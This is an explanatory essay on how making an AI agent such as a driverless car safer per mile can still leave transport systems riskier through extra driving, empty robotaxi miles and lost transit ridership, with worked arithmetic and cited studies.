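# When making an AI agent safer entrenches a riskier overall system

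## The claim, its premises and the comparisons it depends on

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Examples include a driverless car and a software assistant that books travel or edits code on its own. Engineers usually judge such an agent by how much harm it does per mile or per task. A city has to consider the total harm from all the ways its people meet the same need, with or without AI. An agent can become safer while the system around it ends up more dangerous than it was, or more dangerous than it could have been.

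Driverless cars are the clearest case because there are crash counts for them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. But suppose many of the passengers would otherwise have taken the bus. For them, the relevant comparison is with the bus rather than a human driver, and it also matters what happens to the bus service once they stop using it.

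### Agent safety and system risk

The same distinction appears in writing about AI in general. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* gives the example of a bank teller who follows every rule and still carries out one step of a fraud. The bank's transaction limits and audit flags catch the fraud. The essay criticises software developers for leaving out their own security controls after seeing a chatbot refuse to write malicious code, but it gives no figures for how often this happens. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) similarly argues that each language model in a group may behave as intended while their interaction produces outcomes that none of them was trained to avoid. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), audits of system and organisational safety are not common in the AI field.

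A simple sum connects the two levels. Call the amount of use of each option u, and the expected harm from one unit of that use h. System risk R is then

R = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + uₙhₙ

with one term for every way of meeting the need: driverless cars, ordinary cars, buses, trains, bicycles. The harm in each term includes harm to third parties, such as a pedestrian whom a car hits. The equation is true by definition, so no data could refute it, and its value lies in bookkeeping. Safety work acts directly on one h. The dispute is over what then happens to the amounts of use, and to the harm per use of the other options.

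Waymo advises readers of its safety data to look at incidents per mile rather than the number of incidents, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even while its rate falls. The rate is the right measure for judging the driving, but judging the system also requires multiplying that rate by the number of miles driven.

The comparison also depends on whether crashes are counted per mile driven or per mile with a passenger. Streetsblog California (2026), reporting on a study of the state's first thousand days of commercial robotaxi service, says almost half of robotaxi mileage is driven without passengers. (The share for human-driven ride-hailing is similar.) Each mile with a passenger therefore takes nearly two miles of driving. If that share held in all of Waymo's cities, its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become roughly 1.3 per million miles with a passenger. Waymo's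 figure for human drivers, 3.77, would change little for private cars, which nearly always carry at least the person who wanted to travel. Waymo's advantage would still be large, but it would shrink from 82% to about two thirds.

For a disaster that must not happen even once, the relevant measure is the probability that it happens at least once. If each of n uses has an independent probability p of causing the disaster, that probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers might justify the deployment of advanced AI, applies this formula to n AI subsystems. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives an example with a million operations, where being 55% sure that all of them are safe requires being about 99.99994% sure of each. If safety work then cut the risk per operation to a third while use grew fivefold, the chance of disaster would rise from 45% to about 63%.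 *Safety Cases* calls the formula naive, with reason, because developers who caught one attempt at a catastrophe would probably tighten their controls or withdraw their systems.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that safety work can entrench a riskier system runs as follows.

1. The improvement lowers the agent's harm per use.
2. It raises use of the agent.
3. Some of that use comes from a better alternative, one that does less harm per use than the improved agent.
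4. The alternative decays as its users leave, and restoring it is hard.
5. So the system stays worse than one that was available.

The last line follows from the others only if it was possible to keep the alternative alongside the improved agent. The argument does not require total harm to rise. Critics and defenders of driverless cars often talk past each other on this point, with defenders showing that crashes have fallen and critics showing that the city could have done better.

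There is good evidence that driverless cars cause less harm per use, as long as they are compared with human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that US regulators require and human benchmarks adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Those benchmarks exclude freeways.

Growth figures make the link from safety to greater use look more certain than it is. Robotaxi service in California has grown by an average of 15% a month since August 2023, according to Streetsblog California, doubling about every five months. But companies were also expanding their service areas, so this growth does not show that safety caused it. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) offers a better comparison, because trips fell among riders in the same markets who never tried Waymo, but it relies on 268 early adopters who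 were unusually heavy users. Safety probably matters most as a condition of being on the market. Critch similarly argues that technology companies have every incentive to pay for robustness, an AI system's ability to keep working when its surroundings change, because they cannot roll out products without it.

Researchers at the University of California, Davis found that 47% of Uber and Lyft trips in California's large urban regions replaced a transit, carpool, walking or cycling trip, according to Streetsblog California's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024). Their data are from 2018 and 2019 and concern human drivers. Waymo's *Clean rides, clear benefits* (2024), a company announcement, reported that 36% of surveyed San Francisco riders had used Waymo to connect to trains, buses or other clean transit. The two findings are compatible, because the same person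 can ride to a train one day and take a car instead of the bus the next.

Whether the alternative is better is a separate question, and people tend to assume the answer. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* gives 0.53 passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles in cars and trucks in 2023, against 0.09 on buses and 0.19 on public-transit trains in 2024. Ordinary cars are about six times as deadly for their occupants as buses. Reducing the car figure by 82% gives about 0.10, roughly level with the bus. Reducing it by 95%, Waymo's reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse, gives about 0.03. Buses already have a higher rate of injuries of any severity than ordinary cars, at 54.3 per 100 million passenger-miles against 42.2.

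This arithmetic is crude because Waymo counts crashes that injured anyone, per vehicle-mile, on city streets, while USAFacts counts harm to passengers, per passenger-mile, across the country. But it is enough to show that the case against driverless cars can't rest on passenger safety alone. It also has to include harm to people outside the vehicle, pollution or congestion. The transit consultant Jarrett Walker (2026) relies on congestion in *The "Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete" Argument*, where he argues that cars of every kind use scarce street space inefficiently, and that in a dense city "if everyone uses a car, nobody moves."

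The sum also leaves out benefits. *Driverless Vehicles Should Replace the School Bus* (Miller and Riggs, 2026) describes a bus in Madison County, North Carolina, whose first passenger boarded at 4:51 in the morning and reached school at 8:04. A bus like that may do very little harm per mile and still be worth replacing.

Public transit can decay before its riders leave. Walker reports increasingly explicit calls in the United States and Canada to let transit decline because robotaxis will replace it. He disagrees, partly because a Waymo ride costs about as much as an Uber or Lyft, which many transit users cannot afford. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, found that only about 7% of US adults had ridden in a driverless car by early 2026. Politicians could therefore cut a bus service before most of its riders have tried the robotaxis expected to replace it.

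*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives the argument its broadest form, applying it to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task. Nielsen argues that alignment work, the part of safety work that makes an AI system act as intended, reduces certain risks but also makes such systems more attractive as products, which speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. He calls this work "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it, while nobody pays enough for the institutions that would stop dangerous technologies from spreading. This version of the argument includes a safer agent and faster adoption, but it lacks a clear alternative for comparison. The alternative is slower development under stronger institutions, which no society has tried with superintelligence and whose harm nobody can measure.

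### Three claims and three baselines

People often confuse three claims about a safety improvement. The weakest is that increased use cancels part of the expected benefit. A much stronger claim, called backfire, is that total harm rises. The third claim is between these in strength. It says that total harm falls but stays higher than it would have been under an available alternative. The five-premise argument depends on this third result, called a shortfall.

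Testing any of these claims requires a baseline to compare the result with. The baseline can be the situation before the improvement, the situation that would have arisen without it, or the best attainable alternative. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In an imaginary town, for example, driverless cars replace ordinary ones and the bus service closes. Each entry in the table multiplies units of travel by harm per unit.

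| Situation | Cars | Buses | System risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: ordinary cars and some buses | 800 × 5 | 200 × 1 | 4,200 |
| Result: driverless cars, no buses | 1,100 × 2 | 0 | 2,200 |
| Best attainable: driverless cars and more buses | 600 × 2 | 400 × 1 | 1,600 |

The driverless car is a great success compared with the situation before, because system risk has fallen by nearly half. The town still suffers 600 units of harm, or 37.5%, more than it would under the best attainable alternative, so by that standard it has failed.

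The safer cars also saved less harm than expected. If use had stayed the same, they would have saved 800 × 3, or 2,400 units of harm, but they saved 2,000. Former bus riders account for 200 units of this offset, because they now travel at a harm of 2 instead of 1, and the other 200 come from 100 units of travel that nobody undertook before. In total, the offset is about 17% of the expected saving.

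Backfire does not occur here, but it would if the improvement were small. If the driverless car's harm per unit were 4 and travel changed in the same way, system risk would be 4,400, more than the town started with, and the offset would be 125%. Backfire is hard to produce when the improvement is large. If the agent were the only option and its harm per use fell by 82%, people would have to use it more than five and a half times as much before total harm returned to its old level.

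A before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things change in the meantime, so regulators compare a measure with what would happen without it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024) use the state of the economy without the regulation as the baseline. Hay and Xie (2023) found that both the US government's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis and a proposed revision encourage a "no-action" baseline, which forecasts the world without the rule. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, recommends that the forecast be realistic. When there is uncertainty, it advises considering several baselines and comparing the options with each.

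Suppose that automatic braking would have lowered the harm of the town's ordinary cars from 5 to 4 over the same years. System risk without driverless cars would then have been 3,400, so driverless cars account for 1,200 units of the improvement rather than 2,000. By the same reasoning, driverless cars did not put the buses out of business if the buses would have lost their riders anyway.

The best attainable alternative is the hardest baseline to define, because anyone can imagine a better town. "Attainable" has to mean something like possible within the same budget, by the same date, and available to someone with the power to choose it. The table also assumes that driverless cars and a good bus service can coexist, but an urban planner writing in The Conversation argues that a city can have efficient driverless cars or streets where people walk, cycle and take transit, not both. If the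 planner is right, the fair comparison is with a town of ordinary cars and many more buses. To match the 2,200 units of the driverless town, that town would have to carry 70% of its travel by bus, up from 20%, which few places could do.

In the example, both the best outcome in the table and the actual outcome include the safer car, so the town's mistake was losing the buses. The criticism applies to the safety work itself only if the safer car caused that loss and nobody could have prevented it.

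Several mechanisms could produce such results. Rebound is extra use, caused by an improvement, that cancels part of the expected benefit, as when safer cars lead people to drive more. Displacement occurs when users leave an alternative, such as public transit. Lock-in means that a better option exists but switching to it has come to require too much money, effort or coordination. Risk compensation occurs when people use a system more dangerously because it has become safer. Competition can push developers to deploy an agent that is safe enough for them but not yet for society. Safety can also postpone a failure until it does more damage. *AI Safety* (2024), by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, illustrates this with a rock climber who is certain to fall, so better chalk only means falling from higher up.

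## Rebound and induced demand: safer cars and more driving

Rebound, measured as a percentage of the expected saving, is easiest to calculate when a safer car replaces an older one and no buses or trains are involved. Let f be the harm per mile after the improvement divided by the harm per mile before it, and let m be the miles driven after the improvement divided by the miles driven before it.

Total harm is then f × m times its old level, and

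rebound = f(m − 1) / (1 − f)

If the new car does half the harm per mile and its owner drives 20% more, the rebound is 20%. Backfire requires m to be greater than 1/f, so the owner of this car would have to drive more than twice as far. If the car were only 10% safer, driving about 11% more would wipe out the gain.

### Coal and new roads

The idea goes back to the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that using coal more efficiently would make Britain burn more of it. In one of his examples, Scottish ironmasters cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Jevons argued that better furnaces made iron cheaper, so people bought more of it. But Scotland was industrialising anyway, so this before-and-after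 comparison does not show how much coal it would have burned with the old furnaces.

The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner faced the same difficulty with roads in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011). Planners have long suspected that new roads create induced demand, meaning travel that would not have occurred without them. A correlation between roads and traffic cannot prove this, because governments build roads where they expect traffic. Duranton and Turner therefore looked for differences in road supply that stem from a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, the railway routes of 1898 and the routes of early explorers. Metropolitan areas along those routes have more highway today, for reasons that have little to do with how much their residents now want to drive.

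The resulting elasticity was about 1, meaning that an area with 10% more interstate highway had about 10% more driving on it. The new lanes therefore did not relieve congestion. The extra traffic came from residents driving more, commercial vehicles and people moving in, and very little was diverted from other roads.

That result does not carry over directly to safety. A new lane saves time, which drivers notice on every trip. A car that was safer but otherwise the same would probably induce little extra travel, because drivers hardly notice a fall in the risk of a crash, and part of the benefit goes to pedestrians and people in other cars. Driverless cars are different because the software that avoids crashes also frees people from driving.

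### What people might do with a car that drives itself

To study how driverless cars might change travel before they were on sale, Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area 60 hours of free chauffeur service within one week. The chauffeurs drove the participants' own cars and would also run errands alone, as a driverless car might. Participants paid for fuel. The researchers tracked their travel that week and in the weeks before and after. Miles driven rose by 83%, from 3,344 to 6,118 across the group, and trips longer than 20 miles rose by 91%.

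One retired woman more than tripled her car travel. She first put this down to novelty ("I had a chauffeur so I wanted to use it!"), but then added that she had wanted to take longer trips for some time and had not done so while she had to drive herself.

A larger version followed near Sacramento between August 2019 and March 2020. The researchers chose 43 households from 4,010 that had answered an earlier travel survey (US Department of Transportation, 2023). *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports that these households' miles rose by 60%. Over half of the increase came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car, and some of the rest replaced transit. *Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle* (Harb, Walker and Malik, 2021), a summary, reports the largest increases for retired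 people's households (121%) and for the households that had driven least before (137%).

These measurements are of real travel, but a chauffeur stood in for the driverless car. Participants may have travelled more because the chauffeur was free and because a week or two is short enough for novelty to matter. Other features of the trial held travel down. Some participants in the pilot felt guilty about sending a person to collect their laundry, the chauffeur was available for only 60 hours a week, much less than a driverless car could be, and participants could not respond by moving further from work. The trial also could not capture the effect of congestion, because 43 households are too few to clog Sacramento's roads. If a whole city drove 60% more, traffic jams would soon discourage some of the new trips.

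The chauffeurs were also ordinary human drivers, so the experiment made travel easier without making it measurably safer. Most of the 60% is a response to convenience. The retired participants in the pilot are a partial exception. They said they trusted their own driving less than they once had, especially at night, so having a safer driver gave them a reason to go out.

Surveys of cars with driver-assistance features come closer to testing safety itself. SSTI's *Partially automated vehicles increase VMT* (2022; VMT means vehicle miles travelled) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in Austin, Texas. Cars with features such as backup cameras and adaptive cruise control were driven about 1,200 miles (10%) more a year. Cars that also had automatic braking were driven about 2,300 miles (19%) more. UT Austin's *Do Autonomous Driving Features Really Make Roads Safer?* (2022) warns that such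 extra driving may offset some of the safety benefit. By the formula above, a 19% increase cancels the whole benefit unless the features cut harm per mile by more than 16%. Backfire is therefore easier to imagine with modest driver aids than with self-driving cars.

But people who drive a lot have more reason to buy these features. Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn (2021), in *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles*, tried to account for this by matching owners who used Tesla's Autopilot with similar people who did not, and still found that the Autopilot users drove 4,884 more miles a year. Matching can control only for characteristics that researchers have recorded. UC Davis' *How Partially Automated Vehicles Could Lead to More Driving* acknowledges that Tesla buyers may have driven more to begin with, or that long hours at the wheel may have made them more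 comfortable with Autopilot.

### What the models add

Most estimates for full automation come from models. Taiebat, Stolper and Xu (2019), in *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use*, treat the price of a mile as fuel plus time:

price per mile = fuel cost per mile + (hours per mile × hourly wage)

They then estimate how driving varies with that price across 114,923 US households surveyed in 2017. The elasticity is about −0.4, so a 10% fall in price goes with roughly 4% more driving. Households respond much more to time costs (−0.4) than to fuel costs (−0.1), and richer households respond more than poorer ones. An automated car lowers the price mainly by reducing the time cost, since passengers can work or rest on the way. They predict that an average household would travel between 2% and 47% more, depending on how far fuel and time costs fall.

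None of those households owned a driverless car. The elasticity comes from data, but the fall in the cost of time is assumed, and that assumption accounts for most of the width of the range.

In a 2026 meta-analysis, Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found an average increase of 5.95% in miles driven, according to *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026). *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (Lopez, 2026) gives separate averages of about 5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for the rest. Sharing helps less than its advocates had hoped, partly because a shared car has to travel empty to its next passenger.

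The number is less precise than its decimal places imply. In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, Riggs (2026) objects that the underlying studies are mostly simulations, often built on travel surveys from before ride-hailing became common. Many of them assume that automation makes travel cheaper or less tiresome, which nearly always leads a model to predict more travel. Riggs is right that pooling the studies cannot remove an assumption they share, but the true figure isn't necessarily lower. Harb and colleagues' review of earlier simulations found increases from 4% to 90%, and Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026) reports that Naz and Mattingly themselves warned that empty trips could as much as double the miles driven in an average city.

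### Miles driven empty

Empty driving is the one part of this that researchers can already measure on real driverless cars. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, May 2026) uses the reports that California requires from robotaxi companies. Between August 2023 and December 2025, Waymo's cars in the state covered 86.3 million miles on 13.8 million trips, with a passenger on board for 53.6% of the distance. They covered the rest while driving to a pick-up, repositioning or waiting for a request.

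Waymo has become more efficient. In the first month, its cars carried a passenger for only 36% of their mileage, and the average trip required 5.1 empty miles, compared with 2.8 at the end of 2025. Riggs cites a fall in the empty share from about 63% to 44% as evidence that companies learn to run their fleets better, which static models leave out. But Abdelhalim found that the share had levelled off at 43% to 45% by the middle of 2025, while the service was still growing fast. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Why, Robot*, he pointed out that companies send robotaxis out from depots, while Uber and Lyft drivers start from homes all over the city.

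Not all of these miles are additional. Uber and Lyft drivers also cover much of their mileage without a passenger, so someone who switches from Uber to Waymo adds little empty mileage, but someone who would otherwise have driven adds nearly one empty mile for every mile they travel.

### The break-even point for crashes

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes puts f at about 0.18, so the break-even multiple, 1/f, is about 5.6.

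The table applies Waymo's rate to the estimates above. Each row assumes that driverless miles replace all human-driven ones and then grow by the stated amount.

| Evidence | Kind | More driving | Injury crashes | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas meta-analysis, average | mostly simulations | 6% | −81% | 1% |
| Taiebat and colleagues, upper end | model based on survey data | 47% | −74% | 10% |
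| Harb and colleagues, 43 households | experiment with chauffeurs | 60% | −72% | 13% |
| Harb and colleagues, pilot | experiment with chauffeurs | 83% | −67% | 18% |
| Abdelhalim, empty miles added to private car travel | measured on robotaxis | 87% | −67% | 19% |

The transport writer David Zipper told Smith that the empty miles "seem to counteract the safety claims" of the robotaxi companies. Those miles offset only about a fifth of the claimed safety benefit, even if every passenger would otherwise have driven.

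It is hard to picture a household driving 5.6 times as much. The average household in Taiebat and colleagues' data would go from 16,254 miles and 482 hours of driving a year to about 91,000 miles and 2,700 hours, or more than seven hours a day. Some of the added miles could be empty trips, which take nobody's time. With an elasticity of −0.39, the cost of a mile in fuel and time would have to fall by about 99% to produce that increase. Taiebat and colleagues also cite earlier studies with much higher elasticities, up to −2.3, for a broader measure of cost that includes owning the car. At −2.3, a fall of about 53% would be enough. A formula fitted to today's costs is a poor guide to changes this large, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how far costs would have to fall for backfire to occur.

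The 5.6-fold figure assumes that human driving disappears, but in a real city many robotaxi miles are driven in addition to human miles. Each robotaxi mile that replaces no human driving adds a little harm, so injury crashes fall only if at least 18% of robotaxi miles replace human-driven miles. Since only 54% of robotaxi miles carry a passenger, at least a third of those passenger miles must replace human driving.

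Ride-hailing gives a rough idea of whether robotaxis meet that condition. If 47% of robotaxi trips replaced transit, carpools, walking or cycling, as the University of California researchers found for Uber and Lyft, at most 53% could replace driving or taxis. That is above a third, but some of those trips would not have happened without robotaxis. The margin is much narrower than "5.6-fold" suggests.

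With cars as safe as Waymo's, extra driving is still unlikely to increase injury crashes overall. Much of the expected reduction in crashes remains under every estimate of extra driving in the table.

### How far the crash record can be trusted

The break-even multiple depends on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. It is about 10 in San Francisco and 2.9 in Los Angeles, based on Waymo's own figures for each city. Waymo's cars perform similarly in both cities, but the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

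The benchmark also corrects for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. The correction is reasonable because companies must report even minor robotaxi crashes, but it comes from national data and may not fit each city. Without it, Waymo's advantage would be about 74% and the multiple would be 3.8.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, found a smaller advantage. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, with or without injuries. Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers overall, though in Austin it had more. A 68% reduction gives a break-even multiple of about 3.1, which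 is well above any increase in the table.

A harder problem is that the extra miles may not resemble those in the record. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticised the data for covering only urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, and the human benchmarks leave out freeways. But the chauffeured travellers nearly doubled their trips of more than 20 miles, and many of those trips would use freeways.

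Waymo has not driven far enough for anyone to estimate its death rate reliably. At the average US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse is encouraging, but it is based mainly on nonfatal injuries.

Extra driving can cancel the benefit for harms that automation reduces only a little, such as energy use, even when it leaves most of the reduction in crashes intact. Taiebat and colleagues calculate that a 38% fall in the cost of time would induce enough driving to cancel the energy saved by a 20% gain in fuel efficiency. They consider a net rise in energy use a real possibility, especially among richer households. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, cites an estimate that automation cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by 21%, but that automated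 electric cars may cause about 8% more greenhouse gas emissions than ordinary electric cars once manufacturing and extra use are included.

### American roads since 1966

The longest test of whether safer cars lead to more deaths began in 1966, when Congress passed the law that led to the first mandatory federal safety standards for cars. These figures are rounded from the US government's road statistics.

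| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (trillions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 50,900 | 0.93 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 54,600 | 1.26 | 4.3 |
| 2014 | 32,700 | 3.03 | 1.1 |
| 2021 | 43,200 | 3.14 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 39,300 | 3.28 | 1.2 |

Between 1966 and 2024, the death rate per mile fell by 78% while driving grew about 3.5-fold. Driving would have had to grow about 4.6-fold to cancel out the lower death rate, so total deaths fell, but only by 23%. Total deaths didn't peak until 1972, so someone looking at the totals in the first few years could have concluded that the law had backfired.

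Attributing all the growth in driving to safety gives a rebound of 71%, which is far too high because the US population grew by about 73% over the same period for other reasons. Compared with a baseline in which driving grew only as fast as the population, the extra driving per person cancelled about 29% of the expected saving. Even that overstates the effect of safety, since incomes rose, suburbs spread and many more women took jobs and drove to them. Seat belts and airbags can account for only part of the increase that those changes don't explain.

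The law wasn't the only reason the death rate fell, either. Roads improved, emergency medicine advanced and police enforced drink-driving laws more strictly. The effect of safety standards on driving can't be isolated from this record, but total deaths fell over more than half a century in which travel grew. Changes in the risk per mile can also outweigh changes in the number of miles driven. In 2020, during the pandemic, Americans drove about 11% less than the year before, but road deaths rose by about 7%.

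### Did ride-hailing raise or lower traffic deaths?

Uber and Lyft are a closer parallel to robotaxis because they also made it easier to travel by car without driving. Studies conflict on whether they increased or reduced road deaths.

In *The Cost of Convenience*, John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi took advantage of ride-hailing reaching US cities at different times to compare cities before and after it arrived. Its arrival was associated with about 3% more traffic deaths, among pedestrians as well as people in vehicles. They also found more driving on main roads, more fuel use, longer delays and more new car registrations. The effects were larger in cities where more people had used transit or carpools, and the findings together fit induced demand.

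Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis reached the opposite conclusion in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (2021). They obtained monthly trip data from Uber for each census tract, an area of a few thousand people, and compared changes in ride-hailing with changes in deaths. They estimate that ride-hailing cut alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1% and all traffic deaths by 4.0%, with the effect concentrated at night and at weekends. When they tested the earlier studies' method, estimates based on Uber's arrival dates were inconsistent and statistically insignificant. Whether Uber was available explained less than 3% of the variation in its use.

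Anderson and Davis measure ride-hailing use better, and the timing of the effect fits the obvious explanation that people who had been drinking took an Uber instead of driving home. But comparing small areas could miss harm that spreads across a city, such as crashes involving drivers on their way to a distant pick-up. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi's citywide comparison could capture that harm, but its measure of ride-hailing is much cruder. Anderson and Davis's estimate is more convincing, though it does not rule out some increase in deaths from the extra traffic.

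If they are right, ride-hailing saved lives by replacing some of the most dangerous driving, even though the cars were no safer and drove many miles empty. The break-even calculation for robotaxis treats every human-driven mile as equally risky. It therefore greatly underestimates the harm a robotaxi prevents when it replaces a drunk driver at two in the morning, and overestimates the harm it prevents when it replaces a careful driver's trip to work.

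## Displacement: when riders leave public transit for automated cars

A robotaxi ride that replaces a bus ride prevents much less harm than one that replaces a drunk driver's trip, because buses are already fairly safe. When enough riders leave a bus line, the transit agency usually runs fewer buses on it, and the remaining riders wait longer, even if they never use robotaxis.

### How losing riders makes a bus service worse

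If passengers arrive at a stop at random and buses come at even intervals, the average wait is half the gap between buses. Running a bus every ten minutes instead of every 20 therefore cuts the average wait from ten minutes to five. More riders justify more buses, so each additional rider slightly shortens the wait for everyone else. Economists call this the Mohring effect, after Herbert Mohring, who described it in 1972. On roads, by contrast, each additional driver slows the others down.

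How much the wait changes depends on how the agency responds. Suppose that N people an hour use a line, that each bus run costs c, and that an hour of waiting costs a rider v. With f buses an hour, the average wait is 1/(2f) hours, so the hourly cost to the agency and its riders together is

cf + vN/(2f)

This is lowest when f = √(vN/2c), so an agency that weighs both costs would set frequency in proportion to the square root of ridership. After losing 20% of its riders, it would run about 11% fewer buses, and the average wait would grow by about 12%. An agency that wants its buses as full as before would run 20% fewer, and the wait would grow by 25%. On a line with a bus every ten minutes, the average wait would grow by about half a minute under the first policy and a minute and a quarter under the second. On a line with a bus every half hour, it would grow by nearly two minutes under the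 first and nearly four under the second.

Longer waits then drive away more riders. Suppose the line loses about 5% of its riders for every 10% cut in frequency. An initial loss of 20% would eventually grow to 26% under the square-root rule, or to 36% if the agency cut service in proportion to ridership. The decline stops in both cases because each round of cuts drives away fewer people than the last. Talk of a transit "death spiral" is therefore usually an exaggeration, since service would disappear completely only if riders were about twice as sensitive and the agency matched every loss with an equal percentage cut.

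When some riders leave transit, those who stay can benefit too, because they're more likely to get a seat. If the agency has enough subsidy to keep its timetable, the remaining riders won't wait any longer.

Robotaxis could also make a bus service worse without taking any of its riders, by adding traffic to the streets that buses share with cars. Six buses on a one-hour circuit provide a bus every 10 minutes. If extra traffic lengthens the circuit to 72 minutes, the same six buses come every 12 minutes.

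### When a better road makes everyone slower

The Downs–Thomson paradox is an extreme result of the same process. Imagine 10,000 commuters who each choose the faster of a road and a railway. Driving takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 250 drivers. The train takes 35 minutes plus the wait, which averages five minutes with 5,000 riders. When riders leave, the railway cuts frequency in proportion, so the wait grows. With 5,000 people on each, both trips take 40 minutes and nobody gains by switching.

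The city then widens the road, so that it takes 300 drivers rather than 250 to add a minute. If nobody switched, driving would take less than 37 minutes. But some rail passengers start driving, the railway runs fewer trains, and so more passengers leave. Travel settles at 7,000 drivers and 3,000 rail passengers, and both trips now take over 43 minutes, more than three minutes longer than before the city widened the road.

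If the railway had kept its old timetable, only 1,000 people would have switched and both trips would still have taken 40 minutes, so the new road would have neither helped nor harmed travelers.

The example relies on strict conditions. Zhang, Lindsey and Yang (2016), in *The Downs–Thomson paradox with imperfect mode substitutes and alternative transit administration regimes*, list the usual ones: a congested road without tolls, a fixed number of travellers, no crowding on transit, and travellers who care only about which option is quicker or cheaper. When they relaxed the last three, a transit agency that had to cover its own costs still let its service deteriorate, but travellers were not always worse off. In their numerical examples, the paradox occurred only when car and transit trips were almost perfect substitutes.

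Whether the paradox occurs also depends on the transit operator's aims. Zhang's *The Downs–Thomson Paradox with responsive transit service* shows that, in its model, the paradox never occurs with a profit-maximising operator, which responds to a better road by running more often or charging less. It always occurs when an agency tries to do its best for travellers while breaking even, because the agency has to cut service or raise fares as riders leave. American agencies fit neither description well. They depend heavily on subsidies, so they don't have to break even on fares, but if the subsidy is fixed, they still have less money when fare revenue falls.

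Driverless cars make time in traffic less unpleasant without adding road space. A passenger who can work on the way might accept a 50-minute ride that a driver would have avoided. Car passengers could then be better off even as trips grow longer and transit gets worse, so it is more likely that only transit riders would lose.

The process can also run in reverse. *Interpretations of Downs–Thomson Paradox with Median Bus Lane Operations* analysed a bus lane that opened in the Jongro district of Seoul in January 2018 and concluded that taking road capacity away from cars can increase the total benefit to travellers.

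### What ride-hailing did to transit

The best evidence on how many riders robotaxis might take from transit comes from Uber and Lyft. Michael Graehler, Richard Mucci and Gregory Erhardt of the University of Kentucky studied 22 US cities and estimated that the companies' arrival reduced rail ridership by 1.29% and bus ridership by 1.7% for each year they operated, according to Streetsblog USA. In San Francisco, where ride-hailing began in 2010, the researchers put the loss of bus riders at 12.7% and calculated that the city would need 25% more bus service to offset it. A loss of 1.7% a year compounds to almost exactly 12.7% over eight years, so the San Francisco figure is probably the 22-city average applied to the city rather than a separate measurement.

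In *Is Uber a substitute or complement for public transit?* (2018), Jonathan Hall, Craig Palsson and Joseph Price had instead found that transit ridership rose by about 5% on average in the two years after Uber arrived, perhaps because Uber helped people reach stations. But far fewer people used ride-hailing in those early years. Both studies also rely on when the companies arrived, which Anderson and Davis found to be a poor guide to how much people used them.

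A larger study supports the pessimists, at least for buses. Erhardt, Hoque and colleagues (2022), in *Why has public transit ridership declined in the United States?*, examined 215 metropolitan areas between 2012 and 2018, when bus ridership fell by 15% and rail ridership by 3%. They attribute a 10% reduction in bus ridership to ride-hailing, more than to any other cause. Cheaper petrol, higher fares, higher incomes, remote work and rising car ownership also contributed. A subway that avoids traffic and runs every few minutes is harder to replace than a bus, and ride-hailing had little effect on rail in the largest metropolitan areas, though it reduced rail ridership by 10% in mid-sized ones.

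A University of California survey asked Uber and Lyft riders how they would have made each trip if ride-hailing did not exist. It covered 7,333 trips by 2,458 people, according to UC Davis. *Barriers to Reducing the Carbon Footprint of Transportation Part 1* (Giller, Compostella and colleagues, 2024) reports that transit was the most common answer, at 30%, while 5.8% of the trips would not have happened.

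The answers varied with people's travel habits. In a related analysis of commuters, those who mostly used transit would otherwise have taken transit for 39% of their ride-hailing trips, compared with 5% for those who mostly drove alone. The transit users also took about five times as many ride-hailing trips per person. Only about 3% of ride-hailing trips connected directly with transit.

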